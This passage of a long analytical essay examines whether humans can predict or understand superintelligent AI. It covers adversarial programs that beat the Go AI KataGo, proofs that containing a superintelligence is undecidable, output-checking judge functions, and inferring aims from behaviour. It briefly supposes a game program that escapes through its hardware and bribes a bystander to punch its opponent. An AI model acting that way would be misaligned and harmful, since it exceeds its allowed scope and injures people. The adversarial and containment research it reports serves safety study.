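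In a small domain such as chess, there are few side effects to miss. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that the best chess programs make moves no human could predict but generally do nothing except play chess. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if humans can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds and can't say sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner within the game, but it is containable in the surrounding room because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

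The boundary of a domain depends on what the agent can reach as well as on the rules of the game, because every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. Yudkowsky gives the far-fetched example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses the transistors in its computer as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being more capable than humans. It may search among options that humans handle badly, and so surprise them even while performing worse than they would. A strange move is therefore poor evidence of superior skill unless the observer already has some reason to think the agent is skilled.

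In the strong form of uncontainability, an agent relies on facts that humans don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even after seeing it. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to people in the eleventh century. They would understand how river water could cool a house, but not why the machine in the sketch should work. If they trusted the visitor who promised to build the machine, they could still predict that the house would be cool, so people need not understand a strategy to predict its result. It is a separate question whether an agent's aims could also be beyond human concepts.

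It is hard to say how often such strategies would turn up, and Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. On one side, human psychology has many unknown pathways, and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although the same kind of human lived in both. On the other side, chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The physicist Michael Nielsen likewise argues that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures even when they can't predict which one will happen. Both kinds of argument seem right about their own examples, which suggests that humans should expect fewer surprises in chemistry than in persuasion.

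Finally, the agent must be better than whatever opposes it. The Elo formula gives two equal players an expected score of one half each, and knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help predict which will win. Skill also has to affect the result, and no amount of it improves the odds in a fair lottery. Elo ratings treat a player's skill as a single number that applies against every opponent, and the Go programs show that this assumption can fail badly.

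### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the best human.

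A second program, the adversary, was trained only to beat KataGo. It began with a random network and played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, so it planned ahead using the network's actual replies instead of guesses. This gave it some of the machine aid that Vinge's principle rules out.

An early version of the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against doing this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed. They trained another adversary, which places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring but reacts too late. Its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%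 for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. But the adversary is a bad Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, a novice himself, also beat it.

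Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records and used it without help from a computer. *Human games*, the project's collection of his games, lists wins in 14 of 15 games against one of the top KataGo bots on the server and in 6 of 9 against another program, Leela Zero. He also won after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He didn't need to predict every move, because he knew one kind of mistake the bot would make.

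Under the Elo formula, the adversary would have had almost no chance. Even a gap of 2,000 points, which is probably too small for a novice against KataGo, implies one win in 100,000 games. The formula assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. But KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

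KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions with such rings, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved network.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was more of Wu's training, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The researchers tried it because KataGo's usual kind might have focused too much on local patterns to recognise a large ring.

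| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
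| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All these attacks use some version of the ring except the one that won 91% of its games, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The rings look much alike to a human and are equally easy to deal with, but what KataGo learned about one kind carried over poorly to the next. A defender who trains against a fixed attack has only that attack to learn, but an attacker who can keep training just needs to find one pattern that the defender hasn't learned.

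More search helped KataGo in some cases. The attack won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But Wang and colleagues also took five decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost to the original adversary and let it search each one with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The Go defeats are consistent with the reasoning about Deep Blue, but they make "real superiority" a much stricter condition, because an agent may be better than every opponent it has met and still lose to a weak one that has looked for its mistakes. As far as the researchers know, players had used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited this weakness. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because making a program robust should be easy there, and they expect it to be harder in the open world.

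However, it would be rash to count on a superintelligence having such weaknesses. The adversaries faced a fixed opponent, with access to its network and no limit on the number of games. An agent that learned from its defeats, or kept others from copying it, would be harder to exploit. KataGo's losses also show that results can mislead us about an agent's aims. Someone who saw only those games might think its aim was to lose its stones, although it was playing to win.

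### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy presents Vinge's difficulty as an impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as humans' inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

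The proof depends on the inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions is as smart as the agent. This is the chess argument again and needs the same provisos. A person who runs a copy of the system on a computer may predict its decisions without being able to reach them unaided. A person who needs a year to work out each decision would produce the same decisions, but few people would call that person as smart as the system. If intelligence includes speed, the inference fails for slow predictors. If it doesn't, the clerk with a pencil is as smart as Deep Blue. The inference is plausible as a claim about unaided humans who have to keep up with the system.

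The conclusion is also modest, since it rules out only a perfect record of predictions. Someone who was right 99 times out of 100 would not contradict it. Yampolskiy grants that people can do better than chance, and he concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but safer AI is still worth working toward. He also mentions a result about cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life. Some of these are so complicated that the only way to learn their exact future is to run them. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that simpler rules can still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them, if the observer gives up the fine detail.

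Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent surprises an observer in proportion to how much smarter it is than the observer. This can't be true in general. If the observer thinks twenty legal moves are equally likely, any of them carries 4.3 bits of surprise, whether the opponent is a grandmaster or a superintelligence.

His proof allows for humans knowing a superintelligence's aims from the start. It concludes only that they couldn't work out its exact actions from those aims, so it gives no reason to think that humans can't know the aims.

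### Rice's theorem

Other proofs come from the theory of computation and do not depend on a difference in intelligence. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this for all programs. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could put a copy of it inside a new program, which would use the checker to predict its own behavior. The new program would then run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it could not have been perfect.

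In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to all non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that some programs have and others don't. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it prints the word "yes" for some input. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

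*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short version of the standard proof, which shows that a perfect checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem:

1. Choose a program q that has the property. Assume that a program that never gives any answer lacks it. (If it has the property, choose a q that lacks it and swap the two roles.)
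2. Take any program M and input w for which someone wants to know whether M stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs M on w. If M stops, the new program takes its own input and does whatever q would do with it.
4. If M stops on w, the new program behaves exactly like q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never gets past the first stage and never answers, so it lacks the property.

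A perfect checker for the property could therefore be used to determine whether M stops on w, for every M and w. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists.

Whether Rice's theorem applies to aims depends on what an aim is. If two programs that respond identically to every input must have the same aims, as Levin's definition suggests, then having a particular aim is a property of behaviour, and no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has that aim. If an aim depends on how a program works inside, so that two programs could behave identically and have different aims, Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply.

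Even a superintelligence could not decide such questions for all programs, including programs far simpler than a human mind.

### What undecidability implies about superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to whether people could contain a superintelligence. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether a program R will harm humans when given input D. A control system would use this procedure to block R if it would cause harm and let it run otherwise.

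Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such procedure can exist by constructing a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and carries out an action that harms humans only after T stops. Anyone who could always determine whether HaltHarm was harmful could therefore solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one action available to it would harm humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable. They add that, by Rice's theorem, people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

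The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A cautious checker could approve only programs it could prove harmless. It would wrongly reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. A sensible engineer would reject HaltHarm without solving the halting problem, because it contains an instruction to harm humans.

The same theorem applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that the programs are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it rests on what such a system might be like, not on the theorem.

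Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a problem on which people have since made progress. A "busy beaver" is the very simple program that writes the most symbols among all programs of its size that eventually stop. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether the best known program with five working states was a busy beaver, because about forty others had resisted analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case is still open and looks far harder.

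*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's work and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any AI system powerful enough for human-level generality will behave unpredictably. This confuses what a system can do with what it does. A computer that can run any program may be used only to display the time at a railway station, and its behavior is then easy to predict.

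### Programs built to be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI system for a desired property, but argue that engineers don't have to build arbitrary systems. Engineers could start with a few components that they have proved to have the property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, and all of them would have the property.

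Their simplest case is an ordinary neural network that passes information through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. The problem is therefore decidable, but trying every input usually takes far too long. With an input of only 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs per second would need around 40 trillion years.

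Melo and colleagues therefore propose using a "judge function" to check each output as the system produces it. If an output fails the test, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. This guarantees that every output passes the test, however complicated the network is, as long as both the network and the judge always stop.

The guarantee is weaker for an agent, which feeds its outputs back in as new inputs and may go on indefinitely. The judge may approve every step without evaluating the whole course of action. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also claim that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable, but this requires a limit on the size of the inputs as well. A program that always stops but accepts inputs of any length can still raise undecidable questions,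 such as whether it will ever give a forbidden answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered proofs of this kind and dismissed them for superintelligence. They argued that such methods work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine that could end epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world. However, they do not prove that a useful system has to be unrestricted. A language model can discuss epidemics even though it takes inputs of limited length and calculates each word in a fixed number of steps. The more serious obstacle is that developers train today's systems instead of assembling them from proven parts, and, as Melo and colleagues note, training comes with no such guarantee.

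Someone also has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. The function must specify which outputs are acceptable, and if the system acts in the world, its writer must foresee the effects of plans that no human could have devised. Even a perfect judge would check only the system's outputs, not its aims. For example, a proof that a chess program makes only legal moves doesn't show whether the program is trying to win or lose.

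## Whether some aims are beyond human understanding

Anyone who knows chess understands that an ordinary chess program is trying to win. The forecasts about Deep Blue relied on knowing that aim. A much larger mind might want something that no human could conceive of. People could then watch it for centuries, or look inside it, without finding a description of its aim that they could understand.

### What a dog cannot learn about its owner

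A dog learns a good deal about its owner's aims, such as when she wants to go out or wants it off the sofa. But if she fills in pension forms, it has no way to find out why, even if she tries to explain. Her retirement is thirty years away, and on Levin's diagram even next month lies outside a dog's cone.

David Wolpert, who works on the limits of knowledge, doubts that his dog can imagine that its metal food can was made from processed rocks, or that machines make the white lines that lengthen across the sky. He describes these doubts in "A sliver of reality", a 2022 essay that the Santa Fe Institute excerpts on its website.

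The dog sees the can and the lines, and presumably nothing about them strikes it as incomplete. So the fact that we don't notice any limit to our own understanding proves little. The analogy is hard to dismiss because other species seem to have limits they can't detect, and human brains came out of the same process of evolution. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first that could grasp everything.

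In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) thinks human language, which people usually cite in reply, is itself badly limited. He asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is limited too. Everything anyone has ever written, in prose or equations, is a finite string of symbols. Reality may happen to be describable in such strings, or humans may notice only the parts of it that are.

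One reason to take this seriously is mathematical. We can list all finite strings in order of length, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every set of whole numbers. If the world has infinitely many possible states, and a goal picks out some set of them, then nearly all possible goals have no finite description in any language.

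However, an agent has to store its goal somewhere. If it runs on a machine with finite memory, the contents of that memory and the design of the machine together are a finite description of the goal, so the goal is not one of Cantor's unwritable sets. The description may still be far too long for a human to read, or may mean nothing to a human who reads it.

The animal analogy also rests on species that have no writing, arithmetic or science. It makes human limits likely without showing where they are.

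### Cognitive closure

Philosophers call the dog's condition cognitive closure. Colin McGinn introduced the term in 1989, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He defined a type of mind as closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the mind as well as the property, so a property closed to rats may be open to monkeys. Being closed to a mind doesn't make a property supernatural.

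McGinn's own example is consciousness. An article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter summarises his view that what humans can perceive limits the concepts they can form, so a human brain can never understand human consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection and brains by observation, and neither method shows them both. McGinn argues that neither method reveals what connects the two, and that no concept built from these sources will let people understand it.

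The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a related distinction between problems, which humans can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they can't. He holds that the inborn structure that lets a child pick up a language in a few years must also restrict what humans can think. He points out that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers.

Jerry Fodor described how such a limit might arise. He argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a person can learn a concept only by guessing what it means and testing the guess. The guess can use only concepts the person already has, so learning can combine the basic concepts a mind starts with but can't add to them. Many psychologists doubt that all learning works this way. Even if it does, a few basic concepts can be combined to form a great many others, just as ten digits are enough to write every whole number.

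McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor wrote about what people can know of the world, and extending their ideas to aims takes a further step. An agent can want anything it can represent. If a larger mind can represent a property that humans can't, it could want more of that property, and no human would understand what it wanted.

This shows that unintelligible aims are possible, but not that they are likely. An agent with strange concepts may still have ordinary aims, just as a physicist who understands quantum field theory may mostly want a bigger house.

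### Humans in the service of ants

Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans can't have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by making humans the superior minds. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of such humans.

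In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because their training covered only tasks that ants understand. In another memoir, the humans have learned to enjoy killing anteaters. They breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they can't form the concept of an anteater farm.

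Conitzer then tries various restrictions on the humans. If they may study freely but must act as before, they identify a deadly fungus while the colonies collapse. If they may only pass on information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are, but not what an infection is. If they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the nest, but can't use an antifungal.

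Giving the humans more freedom also produces odd results. In one memoir, they cover Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to keep the anthills on Earth safe and unchanged. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences concludes that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

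Conitzer aims to show that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it obeyed them. The Council's question may not have an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a different kind of creature.

The stories are less persuasive about aims. An ant can't understand a laboratory on Mars, but the laboratory serves the safety of ants, which is about as familiar an aim as an ant could have. The anteater farms are also a means. An ant that watched the farmers kill anteaters would naturally and wrongly conclude that they wanted to protect the colony. But it most obviously lacks the idea of a farm, without which the killings look like defence. The memoirs therefore give much more support to the claim that a larger mind's *methods* would be beyond us than to the claim that its aims would be.

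### Lacking a concept, lacking time and lacking a fact

Someone who says that humans "couldn't understand" what a larger mind wants may mean that humans lack the concepts, that they lack the time or memory, or that they merely don't know. Asking what would solve the problem helps to distinguish these cases. If a man digs a hole in his garden every night, his neighbours don't know why, but they would understand if he honestly told them. A dog, however, lacks the concepts to understand a pension form, no matter how it is explained.

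People can easily mistake a lack of time or memory for the lack of a concept. Suppose an aim consists of a huge number of conditions, each in plain English, and can't be stated more briefly. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 44 million words a year, or 2.2 billion in fifty years. If the shortest statement of the aim ran to three billion words, no single reader could finish it, even though they could understand every line. A team could share the reading, and a computer could search the text, but nobody would ever have the whole aim in mind.

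Aims that are hard to summarise may be more common than inconceivable ones. Human values could be an example, since philosophers have looked for a short summary of them for more than two thousand years without agreeing on one. A mind whose aims came from a long process of learning rather than a designer's instructions might have aims that are just as hard to summarise.

A person could still know part of such an aim. A reader who had finished a tenth of the text would know many things the agent wanted, and might predict it well wherever those conditions mattered. Reading more would not help in this way if the reader lacked a concept needed to understand the aim. The undecidability results discussed earlier are a separate obstacle, because they would also limit the larger mind.

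### The case that humans can understand anything

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He relies on the fact that a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that a brain is a physical system that such a computer could simulate, and that creating and understanding explanations is a kind of computation. Humans can already create and understand explanations, and they can extend their memory with paper and machines. So on his view, another mind could be faster or have more memory, but it could not have explanations that humans are unable in principle to understand.

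The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk who runs Deep Blue's program with a pencil might learn nothing about chess. Deutsch would say that the clerk is only following instructions, whereas an explainer creates and criticises ideas. That is fair, but then the universality of computers is not enough to support his conclusion. He also needs the claim that human creativity is universal, which his opponents deny.

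His conclusion is also about what is possible in principle. An explanation that took ten thousand years to follow would count as understandable by humans in his sense, even though no one alive could understand it.

Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick make a more modest case. They accuse McGinn of inferring that humans can't represent something accurately from evidence that they can't grasp it intuitively. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, for example, but a student can calculate the distance between two points in it. With Taner Edis, they add that people can understand more with notation, instruments, computers and colleagues than with their brains alone. People can combine these aids in endless new ways, so anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond human understanding should show that no combination of them would help.

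Wolpert thinks that human abilities remain severely limited, even with language to extend them. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, could keep extending human understanding, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond brains like ours. As evidence that something might be, he points to quantum physics, which people still have no good intuitive understanding of after a century.

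Physicists use quantum mechanics every day to calculate what atoms will do. If an agent wanted to hold a million atoms in a particular quantum state, physicists could write down its aim exactly, whether or not they could picture it. An accurate representation of an aim matters more than a mental picture for knowing what an agent wants.

In *The limit of human intelligence*, Acharjee and Gogoi (2024) try to prove that human intelligence is limitless by arguing that people will go on making both deductive and other inferences for as long as they live. This doesn't follow, because people could make inferences forever and still never understand some things, just as someone could count even numbers forever without reaching an odd one.

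The general question remains unsettled, because pessimists can't name an inconceivable truth and optimists can't check every truth to show that humans could conceive of it. Boudry and Vlerick's distinction lowers the standard humans have to meet, though, because an observer can state an aim and plan around it without any intuitive feel for it.

### Vast aims and strange aims

An agent might want as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone, the region of space and time that it could still affect. It might take apart galaxies for billions of years. In Levin's terms, its goal is about as large as a goal can be, yet a child who knows what a paperclip is could explain that goal to a friend.

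A small aim can be much harder to understand than a large one. A perfumer may spend an afternoon at one table trying to get a single bottle to smell right. A colleague born without a sense of smell has no idea what "right" is like.

This difference between size and strangeness is hard to see in the dog analogy, because a pension is far away in time and also depends on ideas that dogs don't have, such as money and contracts.

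The perfumer's colleague can also learn something about her aim. He can say that she wants a certain smell, fetch the bottles she asks for, and tell from her face when she has succeeded. A larger mind might similarly want experiences that humans can't have, much as Thomas Nagel argued that humans can't know what it is like to be a bat. People might still learn which conditions produced those experiences and expect the mind to seek them out. They would then have real but incomplete knowledge of its aim.

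If a goal is a set of states that an agent tries to bring about, a concept is a short way to say which states belong to the set. A larger mind might have a short rule for its aim, while humans who lacked the concept would have only a list of examples. They could add to the list by watching the agent, but they couldn't be sure what it would want in a case unlike any they had seen. Sometimes, though, people can work out the rule from the examples.

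### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became much stronger than any human. Its developers trained it to win, so its final goal is known. To win, it pursues smaller goals, such as gaining space or getting a piece to a better square, and some of its plans look strange even to the best players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether humans could learn the ideas behind such plans.

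AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, v. To find how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied the matching entries and added up the results, which gives v · z. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for the simplest v, meaning the one whose entries had the smallest total size, that satisfied

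v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the candidate concepts were familiar or useless, so the researchers applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checking whether that version improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be new to humans, so they kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

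The pupils were four of the world's best chess players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them in its acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

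| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the extra move is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

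Other concepts were harder to pass on. Results improved on eight of the thirteen, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The 2023 version describes a failure with a concept about valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its pawn advance in a later one, because Black had a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn. In its calculations, AlphaZero treated the rook as misplaced and kept advancing.

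Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary positions instead. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves, although the researchers think players this experienced are less likely to do that. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because Schut and colleagues report that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

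If the gains are real, the players learned to use ideas that nobody had put into words for them. The researchers describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. People can apparently learn a plan from examples well enough to use it, even when no definition is available.

This is encouraging about minds somewhat more capable than ours, but the gap between a grandmaster and AlphaZero is far smaller than the gap between an ant and a human. The grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, and they could follow AlphaZero's reasoning once they saw it. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, and everyone involved already knew AlphaZero's final goal. The experiment shows that people can learn some unfamiliar instrumental goals when they know what those goals are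 for. Learning an unfamiliar final goal would be harder, because the pupils would have no wins and losses to show them that they had understood it.

### Whether different minds form the same concepts

Humans would have a better chance of understanding the aims of far more capable minds if capable minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. AlphaZero provides some evidence that they do. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became detectable around the point in training when its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

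Schut and colleagues offer a crude measure of what is left over. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent patterns in its responses. In one late layer they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. The two sets may overlap less than these totals suggest, and the number of patterns is at best a rough proxy for the number of concepts. Still, AlphaZero and humans don't seem to play chess using wholly separate concepts.

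Researchers have looked for similar agreement between AI models of different kinds. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola propose that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They gave pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, then checked whether items close together in one model were also close together in the other. More capable language models agreed better with the vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

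In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris found stronger agreement among text models. They translated one model's representations into another's without training on matched examples.

These models may agree because they all learned from text and pictures that humans produced. AlphaZero avoids that problem, but it played chess by the same rules as humans, and those rules make some ideas useful to anyone who plays. The physical world may have the same effect on a larger mind, which would probably have some use for temperature and distance, as we do. Such a mind might also have any number of concepts that we lack, and tests on models that know roughly what humans know can't show how many.

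Shared concepts would also leave its aims open, as with the two people who wanted opposite things for the same forest.

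## Inferring aims from behaviour

People routinely infer each other's aims from behaviour. If one person fences off a forest and another orders chainsaws, a neighbour can usually tell, without asking, who wants to protect it and who wants to cut it down. Computer scientists have turned this kind of inference into a procedure called inverse reinforcement learning.

### From choices back to rewards

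A reward function gives a number to every action in every situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. A planning program takes a reward function and works out a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by looking for a reward function that would explain an observed policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

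Suppose a woman walks to work through the park on nine mornings out of ten and along the main road on the tenth. One common method assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them, so they usually take the better option but sometimes slip. On that assumption:

value of park − value of road = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

The strength of preference inferred from a walker's choices depends on how careless she is, and its unit is arbitrary. A careful walker with a slight preference for the park and a careless one with a strong preference could both choose it nine times out of ten.

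Many reward functions would explain the same walks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of a perfectly rational agent's rewards would change neither its behaviour nor the order in which it ranks its options. More observation can remove other ambiguities. The woman may like the park's trees or its quiet, and we can't tell which from her usual walk. But if a brass band plays there one morning, whether she still goes will show how much the quiet matters to her. Watching a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment would resolve all ambiguities of this second kind.

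The remaining ambiguity comes from irrationality, and more watching doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a man has lit a cigarette every morning for twenty years while trying to give up. The exponential rule allows for random slips, but he makes the same mistake every day, so an observer using the rule would infer that he values smoking highly. To find out what he really wants, the observer also has to know how he goes wrong.

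### Three readings of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

Take a man who waters his tomatoes every evening. Three accounts of him fit perfectly:

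| Account | Reward for watering | Reward for not watering | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Mechanism that wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Waters the tomatoes whatever the reward |

This is underdetermination, where the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts of an agent's goals. Any reward function fits any behaviour, however complicated, if the planner is strange enough. For example, the man might want his tomatoes to die but have a planner that ignores what he wants.

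Most people would reject the perfect minimiser as needlessly contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity gives no reason to reject it. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a complete account of a person's planner and rewards can easily work out the person's policy. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
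2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of program are enough to produce any of the three accounts in the table. All three are therefore about as short as an account can be.
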